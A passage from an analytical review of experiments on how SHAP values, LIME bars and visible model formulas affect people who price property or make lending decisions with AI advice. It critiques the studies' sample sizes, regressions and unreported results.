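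The AI's training data contained no flats from Chemnitz. The researchers chose the city because its housing market is very different from those of the seven big cities, which have higher wages, more liberal politics and faster population growth. Their analyses found that the features that best predict asking prices in Frankfurt and Cologne differ considerably from those that matter most in Chemnitz. The experts evidently knew that Chemnitz is cheaper. Those in the no-aid arm priced the flat at roughly 5,000 euros per square metre, about half the 9,600-euro average they had seen for the big cities. Experts in the explained arm also set a lower general price level, but they still applied what they had seen about Green voters in the west.

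The direction of this carry-over is more believable than its size. Each expert priced only one flat in Chemnitz, and the share of Green voters had three levels, so the 153 estimates are split across nine cells of about 17 each. A regression in the Bauer and colleagues appendix puts the effect of the explanations at −1,902 euros when the share of Green voters was low (standard error 878) and +1,742 euros when it was high (standard error 912). The 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about −3,600 to −180 euros for the first estimate and from about −50 to +3,500 euros for the second.

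The estimates are also much larger than the changes in belief that supposedly caused them. SHAP values increased the average change in a belief by only about 134 euros. Even an expert who adopted the SHAP values completely would put the gap between a district with many Green voters and one with few at 652 + 613 = 1,265 euros. In Chemnitz, the gap in the explained arm was more than twice that. Chance probably inflated this gap. When cells are this small, only a very large difference can reach significance, so significant differences tend to be overestimates.

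To link the carry-over to changed beliefs, Bauer and colleagues split the experts at the median change in their beliefs about Green voters. Among the 81 experts above the median, the effects were −3,460 and +3,907 euros. Among the other 72, they were +496 and +84 euros, neither significant. This fits their account, but the two groups were not randomly assigned, because the explanations affected who ended up in each. A large change in the explained arm could come from accepting the SHAP values, while in the no-aid arm it mostly means that the expert's guesses were unstable. The comparison above the median is therefore partly between different kinds of people.

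The same passage contains the expert study's only statement about accuracy, which is that the arms did not differ significantly in how far the experts' estimates were from the actual asking prices. Bauer and colleagues give no figures. The statement appears in the discussion of Chemnitz, so it probably refers to that one flat, and citing it as a finding about prices that experts set with the AI's help would be a mistake.

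Average estimates can move by 1,600 euros without a change in accuracy if they go from too high to too low by a similar amount. For example, if the asking price in a district with few Green voters was 4,000 euros per square metre, the average estimate was 752 euros too high in the no-aid arm and 860 euros too low in the explained arm. The test was also weak. With about 50 experts per arm and one estimate from each, it would reliably detect only a difference in average error of more than half a standard deviation, or about 830 euros per square metre if the errors had a standard deviation of 1,500 euros. The explanations could therefore have made the experts' estimates considerably more or less accurate without the test detecting it.

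### The eight flats priced with the AI's help

Stage II should have provided much better evidence. Each expert priced eight flats, for 1,224 estimates in all, and the researchers had the AI's price and the asking price for every flat. But neither the paper nor the appendix reports how close the estimates came to either price in each arm. Readers therefore cannot tell whether SHAP values made the experts follow the AI more or less closely, or whether the AI improved their prices at all.

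The data would allow a fairly good answer. The simplest measure is the average distance between the experts' estimates and the AI's price, compared with the same distance in the no-aid arm, where nobody sees the AI. Weight of advice also requires a first estimate, which the experts did not give for these flats. Adding an expert's Stage I slider settings for a flat's three features to the 9,600-euro average would approximate it.

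The researchers also asked the experts in both aided arms how much they had used the AI's advice in their valuations, how safe they felt relying on it and how accurate they thought it was. They collected these answers as control variables and do not report them by arm, but self-reported reliance would be a poor substitute for the experts' prices anyway.

The omission probably reflects the purpose of the study. The first version of the paper, which Bauer and colleagues published in June 2021, described only a lending game with laypeople. They added the experts later to find out whether the changes in belief extended to professionals and carried over to another market. But they also warn that explanations could make colleagues' decisions diverge, because people with different prior beliefs accept different explanations, and they advise managers to watch for this. They could have tested this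 warning directly by reporting the spread of the Stage II prices in each arm.

### Agents who could hand the price to the AI

Some of the same researchers later measured how professionals use an AI in a different kind of task. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, the experiment that found no learning from SHAP plots, real estate agents could delegate each flat to the AI. The table shows the results for flats whose descriptions the agents saw before deciding whether to delegate.

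| | No explanation | SHAP plots before the task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flats delegated to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Agents' average error on flats they kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| AI's average error on delegated flats | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error on all flats | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanations nearly halved the overall error, the most favourable result for SHAP among the team's experiments. More delegation accounts for only part of this improvement. If the agents without explanations had delegated 54% of flats and the errors in each row had stayed the same, their average error would have fallen by 45,000 euros to about 290,000 euros, compared with the full improvement of 151,000 euros. The rest came from lower errors on both kept and delegated flats, although the difference on delegated flats was only marginally significant. Von Zahn and colleagues conclude that the explanations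 made agents less overconfident and so better at recognising which flats to delegate.

The true benefit may be smaller than this. The agents also allocated some flats before seeing any description, when they could not have known which ones they would price badly. Without explanations, their errors were about 139,000 euros lower on the flats they kept blindly than on those they kept after reading the description. Either the descriptions led them to keep the flats they would price badly, or a few expensive flats with huge errors happened to be among those they kept after reading. In the second case, some of the apparent benefit of the explanations was also due to chance.

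Agents in both arms would have done better to delegate everything. The AI's average error across all flats was 113,524 euros, compared with 183,929 euros in the explained arm. Only 11% of the agents' own prices in one arm and 14% in the other were within 10% of the asking price. When the AI is this much better, almost anything that increases delegation will look like an improvement. The agents did have something to contribute, though, since always picking the better of the agent's price and the AI's would have reduced the average error to 92,450 euros.

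A second experiment used an AI with a smaller advantage. The researchers asked finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, and kept 152 after excluding inattentive participants. Explanations helped again, but much less than in the first experiment. They raised delegation from 53.5% to 59.1% and correct predictions from 63.2% to 66.0%.

These experiments only partly make up for the missing Stage II results. The agents chose without seeing the AI's price for the flat, and the plots described the model in general, so they could not use SHAP values to judge a particular price or move part of the way towards it. A valuer who sees a prediction of 460,000 euros with its SHAP values can do both. The experiments also had no arm without an AI. Finally, average errors do not reflect one drawback of delegation. In *Please Take Over*, agents with extensive knowledge put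 in less effort when they had explanations, although they are the people most likely to notice what the model has missed.

### The lending game

Bauer and colleagues' best evidence on how people use predictions they can see comes from the lending game, their Study 1. They recruited 607 laypeople on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave each 10 units of money per round. A participant could keep the money or lend it to a borrower. Participants who lent ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so lending earned more on average than keeping the money when the chance of repayment was above 50%.

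The borrowers were real people who had already made their decisions in an earlier study at a German university. Participants saw ten characteristics of each borrower, including agreeableness, patience, competitiveness, gender and whether the borrower had siblings. The researchers deliberately chose characteristics that few people have firm opinions about in this context. An AI used the same ten characteristics to predict whether the borrower would repay.

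Everyone first made ten decisions alone and then twenty with the AI. In these twenty rounds, 306 participants saw only the prediction, stated in a sentence without a probability. The other 301 also saw a LIME explanation, which showed an unnumbered green or red bar for each characteristic. Longer bars meant stronger effects. In a final stage, participants decided about the first ten borrowers again, without help. Participants got no feedback between rounds. No group worked without the AI throughout, so the first ten decisions have to serve as the comparison.

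Bauer and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much the decisions depended on the AI's prediction and on each characteristic. The standardised weight on the prediction was 0.224 for participants who saw it alone and 26.8% lower, at 0.164, for those who also saw explanations. In a regression comparing the two groups directly, the difference was 0.051 (standard error 0.016), or about 23%. The groups expected the AI to be about equally accurate, 70.6% without explanations and 71.8% with them, so lower expectations do not explain the difference.

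This weight does not capture all of the AI's influence, because participants in the explained arm also saw the AI's reasoning in the bars. Participants who saw only predictions paid less attention to the borrowers' characteristics than before, presumably because the AI had already assessed them. Explanations drew attention back to some of these characteristics, especially competitiveness, which had LIME's longest red bars. The results show that participants did not manage to follow the AI faithfully by copying its reasoning instead of its conclusion, though this is possible in principle.

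Participants who saw only the AI's predictions made the more profitable choice in 63.1% of cases, and those who also saw explanations did so in 57.5%. Before getting the AI's help, both groups had done so in just over 60% of cases. If they had followed every prediction, they would have been right 69.3% of the time.

### Why the explained predictions did worse

Almost all of the loss came from the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, participants who saw explanations refused the loan 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for participants who didn't. For other borrowers, the rates were 23% and 19.4%.

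Overruling these predictions made participants less accurate. For the most competitive borrowers with positive predictions, participants were right in 53.5% of cases with explanations and 78.9% without. These figures nearly match the shares of predictions they followed, so almost all of these predictions were correct.

The most likely mistake is double counting. Suppose the AI starts from an average repayment chance of 60%, subtracts 15 points because the borrower is very competitive and adds 12 for other characteristics. The result is 57%, so it predicts repayment. A participant sees the long red bar next to competitiveness and decides the loan is too risky, even though the prediction already includes that risk. Bauer and colleagues describe the error more generally as giving too much weight to a trait that participants already held against borrowers. In the first stage, participants lent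 to the most competitive borrowers in only 56.3% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the others.

The effect persisted after the AI's help ended. In the final stage, participants who had seen explanations were right in 56.5% of cases, compared with 62.7% for those who had not. The group that had seen explanations again gave fewer loans to the most competitive borrowers, although these borrowers repaid about as often as everyone else.

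How harmful the explanations were depends on the repayment rate, which the participants did not know. Around 80% of the borrowers in the aided rounds repaid, so lending to everyone would have been right more often than following the AI. The table separates borrowers who repaid from those who did not. The figures for those who did not repay are approximate and derived from the published scores.

| | Loans made to borrowers who repaid | Loans refused to borrowers who did not | All correct decisions |
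|---|---|---|---|
| No help (first stage) | 66.1% | 41.2% | 60.5% |
| Bare predictions | 64.6% | about 57% | 63.1% |
| Explained predictions | 57.5% | about 58% | 57.5% |
| Following every prediction | 69.7% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| Lending to everyone | 100% | 0% | about 80% |

Bare predictions helped participants avoid bad borrowers without making them turn away many good ones. Explanations barely increased refusals of bad borrowers, but they reduced lending to good ones by seven percentage points. Because so many borrowers in the game were good, participants did worse with explanations than with no help. If only half of the borrowers had repaid and participants had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 54% of the time without help, 61% with bare predictions and 58% with explanations. Explanations would still have made the AI less useful, but participants would have done better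 with them than with no help.

Another weakness is that the game had hundreds of participants but only 50 borrowers. Nineteen of these borrowers were in the top category for competitiveness, and the costly refusals involved only those among the 19 whom the AI expected to repay. A different sample could have included some borrowers whom the participants were right to suspect.

People can also overrule an AI because they object to its reasons. In another lending experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that participants rejected the AI's most profitable recommendation more often when the explanation showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. These decisions are errors if judged only by profit, but the participants may have considered them worth the cost. Competitiveness gives people no similar moral reason to reject a prediction.

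### From lenders to valuers

The lending game shows that an explanation can do harm even when users are free to ignore it. Participants in both arms saw the same predictions, but those who also saw a true account of the model's reasoning made worse decisions. Bauer and colleagues found the changes in belief both among laypeople with LIME and among experts with SHAP. The evidence for lower weight on predictions and lower accuracy comes only from the lending game, and it is unsafe to assume the same effects in property valuation because the two settings differ in several ways.

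One difference is that a lender has to say yes or no, while a valuer can adjust by degrees. A small extra doubt can make a lender refuse a good loan and lose the whole gain. If a model predicts 8,700 euros per square metre after subtracting 300 for a busy road, a valuer who double counts the road by subtracting the 300 again arrives at 8,400, an error of about 3%.

The German experts saw only three of the ten SHAP values, so they could not add up the euro amounts to check the predicted price. They could easily have missed that this price already included each deduction. A display with the starting value, all ten contributions and the total would make this clearer, and valuation companies could test it cheaply.

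It also matters whether the user knows something the AI does not. Participants in the lending game had no extra information about borrowers, so they had little reason to overrule the AI. A valuer who has visited the flat may have good reason to, and an explanation can help by showing whether the model has already taken into account a problem the valuer noticed. It is uncertain whether people would use explanations this way. In a further experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate.

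In the team's experiments, explanations made lenders rely less on predictions they could see but made real estate agents delegate more flats to an AI whose prices were hidden from them. A company therefore cannot predict from these results whether SHAP values will make its valuers more or less willing to follow a model.

Bauer and colleagues name the lack of feedback as a main limit of both the lending game and the expert study. They withheld it because feedback would have made the effect of the explanations harder to isolate, and because many professionals have to use predictions long before they learn the outcomes. They expect feedback to matter but do not know in which direction. Users who discover that the AI outperforms them might become more open to explanations that contradict their views, but users whose beliefs the explanations have confirmed might forgive the AI's mistakes too readily.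 Valuers eventually see many sale prices, so one who keeps counting the busy road twice may notice the error.

They also tested only explanations of individual predictions, and suggest that an overview of the whole model might make users less selective. The later experiment with real estate agents used such overviews and had better results. But it also hid the AI's prices and replaced advice with delegation, so we can't tell whether the type of explanation made the difference.

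## Laypeople pricing apartments with transparent and opaque models

The German experts gave no initial estimates for the flats they priced with the AI's help, so their weight of advice is unknown. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already collected such estimates in one of four experiments in which American laypeople priced New York apartments. They first posted the work in 2018 and published it in full in 2021. Later studies adopted much of its method, including showing all participants the same predictions and changing only how the model looks.

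None of the participants priced property for a living, and none saw SHAP values. Some saw the model's whole formula, which is exact and doesn't depend on background data. In those respects, the formula is a better explanation than SHAP can offer.

### The models and the task

The apartments came from a listings website and had sold on Manhattan's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. Participants saw eight features of each: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The simpler of the two models used only bathrooms and floor area:

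$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000$$

For an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet, this gives $700,000 + $1,140,000 − $260,000 = $1,580,000. The screen showed predictions to the nearest $100,000, so participants saw $1.6 million.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five arms. Four arms had a model with either two or eight features and either a visible or a hidden formula, and the fifth had no model. To make the two models agree, the researchers kept the two-feature model's coefficients for bathrooms and floor area in the larger model and estimated only the other six. They then chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price. The extra features added little accuracy, since each model explained 82% of the variation in prices.

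The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with about 250 in each arm. Each received a flat $2.50, regardless of accuracy. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each one, and then priced twelve new apartments without feedback. Before pricing each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict and then saw the actual prediction. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, in case Manhattan's prices had confused participants from elsewhere.

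### Ordinary apartments

As the researchers expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even the people whose model was hidden. The average errors of these two groups differed by $129,000 in the first experiment. Everyone who saw a formula could have calculated the prediction exactly, but few people will do eight multiplications when they are paid a flat fee.

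The researchers had predicted that people who could see the model's two-feature formula would set prices closer to the model's than people whose model used a hidden eight-feature formula. On the ten ordinary apartments, they found no significant difference in either experiment (p = 0.50 and p = 0.63). They had planned the first experiment to detect a gap of $50,000, about 4% of the average price, so it could have missed a smaller one.

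In that experiment, people who could see the model's short formula reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their prices did not reflect this extra confidence, and the difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment. A company that surveys its staff about trust in a pricing tool may learn little about how they use it.

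The planned comparison changes the number of features and the visibility of the formula together, but the paper's appendix analyses their effects separately. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula ended up slightly further from the model's prices than people who couldn't (p = 0.016). This difference was about as large with two features as with eight, but people who saw the eight-feature formula ended up furthest from the model's prices. They may have been put off by the formula's length, or by an odd coefficient that lowered the price for each additional room, which resulted from the correlation between total rooms and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

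None of this affected accuracy much. Across the four arms with a model, average errors differed by at most $16,000 on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. People with a model were much more accurate than people without one, but would have done even better using its predictions unchanged.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

The researchers used the last two apartments to expose a flaw in both models, which add $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the home is. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million and the eight-feature model at $1.10 million. The researchers invented the other, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and both models priced it at about $1.5 million. It has no true price, but $1.5 million is surely too much. The researchers judged whether people had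 noticed the mistake by how far people's own prices were from the model's.

People who saw the model's formula stayed closer to its inflated prediction for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment than people who did not, both in the first experiment (p = 0.003) and in the second (p < 0.001). The researchers had expected the formula to help, because anyone who looked at it could see that bathrooms contributed $1,050,000 to the price.

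A visible formula made a bad prediction only slightly more persuasive. The paper's variance tables imply that it kept people about $37,000 closer to the model's price in the first experiment, or 2.5% of that price. In the second, with prices a tenth as high, the difference was about $6,700, or 4.5%. Participants differed from one another by far more, with a standard deviation of almost $200,000 in the first experiment.

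Results for the real apartment with two bathrooms are harder to interpret than those for the three-bathroom apartment. In the first experiment, showing people the model's formula had no significant effect on how far their prices were from the model's, yet people who saw the formula were significantly further from the true price. An estimate between the true price and the model's prediction gets closer to one as it moves away from the other, so the two tests should roughly agree unless many estimates fell outside that range.

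These experiments also tested only one kind of mistake. Every unusual apartment had too many bathrooms, and the model always priced it too high. A visible formula might have a different effect when the model misses something that lowers or raises the price, such as noise or a view.

### Estimates before and after the advice

In the third experiment, the researchers measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's price, as a share of the distance between the two. They recruited 1,000 new participants, who priced all twelve apartments before seeing the model. Then, for each apartment, they saw their first estimate and the model's prediction and entered a final price.

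The planned comparison between the visible two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature one again found no significant difference in weight of advice (p = 0.21) or in distance from the model's price (p = 0.38). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues go too far in summarising this as no significant difference between the arms, because they also test the two factors separately in their appendix. There they find a significant effect on weight of advice from the visibility of the formula (p = 0.001) but not from the number of features (p = 0.15).

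The signs of the published tests imply that people gave the model more weight when they could see its formula. The difference is about 0.23 standard deviations of people's average weights, which most researchers would call small. The extra weight probably made prices more accurate, because the model was better than the participants at pricing ordinary apartments. But in the first experiment, people who could see the formula ended up further from the model. The two procedures differed in several ways, and the paper does not discuss the reversal. A company could not infer from these results whether showing a formula will make people follow a model more or less.

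A fifth group of 197 people saw the same thing as the group with the hidden eight-feature model, except that the label read "Human Expert" instead of "Model". The label made no significant difference to weight of advice (p = 0.70) or to the distance between people's final prices and the advice (p = 0.66). With about 200 people in each group, the test could have missed a difference of up to a quarter of a standard deviation.

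The researchers had reason to expect a difference, because in earlier experiments by Jennifer Logg, people who knew nothing about the quality of the advice followed it more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that their participants stopped caring about the label as they gained experience with the adviser. This is possible, but the participants saw predictions for only twelve apartments and, as the paper describes the procedure, never learned how accurate any of the predictions were.

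### Why a visible formula hid the mistake

In the third experiment, people who saw the model's formula were unexpectedly now just as good at correcting its price for the three-bathroom apartment as people who didn't (p = 0.85). Something in the new procedure had removed the earlier difference, and the researchers proposed two reasons.

One is anchoring. In the first two experiments, people set their own price while their guess about the model's prediction was still on the screen. Someone with the two-feature formula could work out that the model would predict $1.5 million. Someone with a hidden model tended to guess lower, perhaps $1 million, apparently assuming that the model would allow for the strange layout. In the third experiment, everyone instead saw their own first estimate, made before the model appeared.

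The other reason is information overload, meaning that a screen full of coefficients draws attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, people had already studied each apartment without a model, so they were more likely to notice the third bathroom.

The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, removed the guessing step and therefore the first kind of anchor. Everyone used the two-feature model, but only half could see its formula. Next to the unusual apartments, half of each group also saw a warning about the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. These apartments included the three-bathroom one from before and an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

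| Experiment | Participants | What people did before setting their final price | Effect of a visible formula on correcting the three-bathroom mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | Guessed the model's price | Corrected less |
| Second, with lower prices | 750 | Guessed the model's price | Corrected less |
| Third | 1,000 | Gave their own first estimate | No significant difference |
| Fourth, without a warning | 397 | Neither | Corrected less |
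| Fourth, with a warning | 403 | Neither | No significant difference |

Without a warning, people with a visible formula again stayed closer to the inflated price, for both apartments (p < 0.001). These people made no guess, so anchoring on a guess can't fully explain the result. The warning led people to correct the model more, and among those warned, the difference between visible and hidden formulas was no longer significant.

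It is less certain how much the warning reduced that difference, because the paper compares a significant result with a non-significant one instead of testing the change between them. If the comparisons were about equally precise, the change was probably real for the 726-square-foot apartment (p ≈ 0.01) but could easily be chance for the 350-square-foot one (p ≈ 0.19).

Another possible explanation is that people noticed the third bathroom but accepted the price because the formula seemed to account for it, by adding three bathrooms at $350,000 each to the value of the floor area and subtracting the adjustment. A warning that the layout is unusual and that people should allow for it would weaken that impression too. The researchers did not record where people looked or ask them to think aloud, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about the reasons.

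If overload were the main cause, people should miss more of the model's mistakes with the eight-feature formula than with the two-feature one, because it fills more of the screen. The first three experiments showed no strong sign of this, so the researchers used only two features in the fourth. Their best evidence for overload comes from the ordinary apartments, where people with the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model's output, followed it least and made the largest errors. Overload may have caused this, or the odd coefficient for rooms may have confused them.

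SHAP values might expose this kind of mistake better or worse than a formula does. If the background apartments had 1.5 bathrooms on average, the SHAP value for bathrooms in the three-bathroom apartment would be 350,000 × (3 − 1.5), or +$525,000. That figure seems harder to miss than the formula's $350,000 per bathroom, which readers have to multiply themselves. But it could also make the price look well founded, as the formula may have done.

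The researchers suggest that software warn people about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate before showing the model's prediction, and hide the model's workings until someone asks to see them. They tested the warning directly. Their third experiment gives some support for asking for an estimate first, but they changed other things in it too. The effect of hiding the model's workings would depend on whether people ask to see them.

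### Business students setting a rent

In an experiment with 363 business students, only about half asked for an explanation of the price recommendation they received. Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, had the students act as hosts on a fictitious website for short-term rentals. The students first learned that similar homes had rented for between $110 and $170 a night, according to *Explaining Away AI Insights*, an article from Smith School of Business, the Canadian school where most of the team works. They chose a price and then received a recommendation based on current market conditions, from either a human or an AI adviser. Before settling on a final price, they could ask the adviser to explain the recommendation.

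One group received advice to lower its price and the other to raise it. Every recommendation would have increased the student's expected revenue. Suppose a host who asks $150 a night has a 60% chance of finding a guest, so the expected revenue is $90. If lowering the price to $130 raises the chance to 75%, expected revenue rises to $97.50. The host gains on average but gives up $20 on the price, and people usually feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They also notice a change in price more readily than a change in probability.

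Accordingly, the students were significantly less likely to accept advice to lower their price than advice to raise it. They were somewhat more willing to follow an AI adviser than a human one, even when the AI recommended a lower price, perhaps because they thought a computer would be better at a task based on data. Real hosts may be harder to persuade. Airbnb has offered them automatic price recommendations for about ten years, and practitioners say that many owners reject these because they overvalue their own property.

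The students preferred the AI, but in the New York study the "Human Expert" label had no measurable effect. The students were reacting to a recommendation they had just received, whereas the New York participants had twelve predictions to get used to their adviser. If a label matters mostly at first, the two results are consistent with each other and with Logg's. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and the students had a preferred price to defend.

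Jenkin and colleagues conclude that seeking an explanation had a limited effect on whether people followed the advice. Students were less likely to request an explanation from the AI than from the human, and many who read one kept their original price. The school's article does not describe what the explanations contained, but it mentions that AI explanations typically include probabilities, which people find hard to use in a decision, and that practitioners had complained to the researchers about the quality of AI explanations. The students were not professionals, and they received explanations from an adviser on request rather than seeing SHAP values beside every price.

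Because the students chose whether to ask, the experiment can't show how an explanation affects a typical person. Those who asked may have been the ones who doubted the advice most. Even if an explanation persuaded some of them, as a group they might accept the advice no more often than students who trusted it from the start and never asked. To measure the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have had to show it to a random half of the students, as Bauer and colleagues did with SHAP values. The experiment does measure how people respond when an explanation is one click away, as a company might well offer it.

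The researchers suggest that people think an AI's explanation will be too hard to understand. In the lending experiment described earlier, Chan found another reason people avoid explanations. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations, which might have revealed that it penalised borrowers for their race or sex. The avoidance faded when the explanations appeared purely financial. People setting a rent have no obvious motive of this kind.

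People may also undervalue an explanation that would complement their own knowledge. In Chan's second experiment, participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation, then received private information that the explanation would have helped them use. This should have made the explanation more valuable to them, but the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that the amount they offered fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers showed them how the explanation and the private information fitted together.

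## SHAP values for house prices tested on online participants

The New York participants saw a model's formula, so their results apply to SHAP values only by analogy. In two later experiments, online participants priced houses with SHAP values on the screen. They were not measurably more accurate in either experiment than participants who saw only the prediction. This may be mainly because neither experiment gave participants usable information that the model lacked.

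### Two estimates for every house

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, asked Americans on Prolific to price houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant first priced twelve houses alone, then saw the model's prediction for each house next to their own estimate and could revise that estimate. The study therefore has the first estimates that the German experiment lacks. The released data contain 5,244 pairs of first and second estimates, from 437 participants and 240 houses. The researchers analysed 421 of the participants, after exclusions they had specified in advance.

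Each participant received $3 plus a bonus of up to $3, which shrank as their squared error grew. A participant with a typical error of $60,000 earned a bonus of $1.80.

The screen listed six features of each house. Four were easy to understand: the year of construction, the living area, the number of garage spaces and the number of fireplaces. The researchers disguised the other two, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", and rescaled their values so that participants could not interpret them.

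They then trained two models. The first used all six features, with enough noise added to make it about as accurate as the second, which used only the four readable features. Their average errors were 14.3% and 14.5% of the sale price, but the six-feature model used information that participants could not use themselves.

Each participant worked with one model and one display throughout. The first display showed only the prediction, and the second added a SHAP value in dollars for every feature. The third showed the same SHAP values and highlighted the features through which the model contributes something people tend to miss, not those where a person's judgment can improve on the model.

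### Measuring what one side knows and the other doesn't

To place the highlights, Guo and colleagues needed a measure of complementary information. Their idea is that any information a person has used should leave a trace in the person's estimates. To find out what people know that a model lacks, start with the people's unaided estimates, the model's predictions and the sale prices for many houses. Train a statistical model to predict the sale price from the AI's prediction alone, and record its average squared error. Then train another that gets both the AI's prediction and the person's estimate. If the second has a smaller error on houses not used in training, people know something useful that the AI's prediction does not contain. The size of the improvement is the value of that information:

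$$\text{value of the person's information}=R(\text{prediction, estimate})-R(\text{prediction})$$

Here $R$ is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the information in the brackets. When the payoff is the negative squared error, the value is the reduction in squared error.

In the first section's example with unrelated errors, the model's typical error was 30,000 euros, and the best combination with the valuer's estimate reduced this to 24,000. The squared error therefore falls from 900 million to 576 million squared euros, and this reduction of 324 million measures the value of the valuer's information. If the errors correlate at 0.75, that value is zero, even though the valuer is just as accurate.

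Swapping the two sources gives the value of the model's information to people. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that radiologists' reports added information to all five image models tested, and that each model added information to the reports.

The measure ignores errors that a statistical correction can remove. A person who always guesses 20% too low is not penalized, because the trained model learns to correct for this. The measure therefore reflects information rather than skill, and gives an upper limit on what a partnership could achieve, which real people may fall well short of.

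The researchers report that, in the house-price experiment, ideal use of the six-feature model would have reduced the average error in people's estimates by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the four-feature model. They had intended the six-feature model to improve estimates more.

The highlights apply the same idea to single predictions. The researchers calculated how much the model's prediction for a house was worth to someone who already had a typical human estimate. They divided this value among the features with the Shapley formula, as SHAP divides a predicted price, and highlighted every feature whose share was at least 25 cents of bonus. The human estimates came from people recruited earlier, so a highlight shows what people in general miss, which may not be what a particular participant missed.

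### What SHAP values added

The table shows how much each group's average error fell between the first and second estimates, in percentage points. The last two columns show the average distance of the final estimates from the participants' first estimates and from the model's price, as a share of the sale price.

| Model and display | Participants | Reduction in error | Distance from first estimate | Distance from model's price |
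|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six features, prediction only | 69 | 5.96 | 37% | 23% |
| Six features, SHAP | 79 | 5.88 | 43% | 21% |
| Six features, SHAP and highlights | 70 | 6.94 | 40% | 30% |
| Four features, prediction only | 74 | 6.33 | 43% | 26% |
| Four features, SHAP | 62 | 6.22 | 46% | 20% |
| Four features, SHAP and highlights | 67 | 5.31 | 46% | 21% |

SHAP values alone did not beat the bare prediction with either model. The bare prediction did better by about 0.1 points in both cases, but these differences are far too small to be meaningful.

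Highlights appeared to help with the six-feature model, as the researchers had expected, but to do harm with the other model. The abstract mentions only the benefit. Averaged over the two models, the three displays produced nearly the same reductions, between 6.05 and 6.15 points.

The reductions exceed the 4.6 and 2.0 points expected from the models' information. This is possible because the expected reductions are measured from people's estimates after a statistical correction, while the participants started from uncorrected estimates. Much of the AI's help was probably basic, such as showing people unfamiliar with Ames what houses there generally cost. Either model could do that, which may be why the six-feature model reduced errors by only 0.3 points more than the other (not significant, p = 0.56).

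The distances suggest that SHAP values made people follow the model slightly more. If every final estimate lay between the first estimate and the model's price, the averages would imply an overall weight of advice of about 0.62 for the six-feature model's prediction alone and 0.67 with SHAP values. For the four-feature model, the figures would be 0.63 and 0.69. Guo and colleagues did not test these differences, and a few extreme answers strongly affect the averages.

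I would not put much trust in the differences between the reductions, because the researchers calculated them from a regression fitted to the percentage errors from both rounds. As printed, its formula has terms for the model and the display but only a single term for the round, so it assumes that the AI's help changed the errors in the same way in every group. The estimated reductions can then differ between groups only if the groups' errors differed over the two rounds combined. Suppose the average error before any help was 30% in one group and 24% in another, and the AI reduced both by a fifth. The reductions would be 6 and 4.8 points, and the first group would seem to have had the better explanation.

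The table gives some reason to suspect that this happened. Participants who saw highlights with the six-feature model had the largest reported reduction, yet their final estimates were also furthest from the prices predicted by a fairly accurate model. Another weakness is that the significance tests treat each participant's twelve answers as independent. Anyone with the released data could test all three displays better by comparing each group's raw errors before and after help.

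### Choosing a display for each house

Even if no display is best on average, software might do better by choosing a display for each house. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Ames data in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*. They trained a neural network to choose among nine options, given a participant's first estimate. It could accept that estimate, use either model's price, or show the participant one of the two models with one of the three displays and ask for a revised estimate. Each participant had seen only one of these six combinations of model and display, so the researchers trained a second network to simulate participants' answers to the other five.

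Always using the four-feature model's price gave an average error of 13.4%, the best result for any fixed choice. The network's choices reduced this to about 10.5%, but explanations contributed almost nothing to the improvement. The network selected a revision in only 29 of 1,044 cases, even when doing so carried no penalty. In the rest, it used one of the models' prices or, occasionally, the first estimate. When the researchers removed the revision option, the error on the recorded answers was 10.56%, compared with 10.61% with the option.

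Showing these participants a model's price and asking for a second opinion was rarely better than using one of the prices already available. The choice of explanation hardly mattered, because there was seldom a reason for the network to show one.

Even the gain from choosing between prices is uncertain. When Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other random divisions of the participants, the network did clearly better than the fixed choice in one and slightly worse in the other. The final test also used new participants but the same houses, each of which had appeared about four times in training on average (1,044 cases across 240 houses). The network may partly have learned which model was closer for particular houses, which would not help with new ones.

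### SHAP values against ranges

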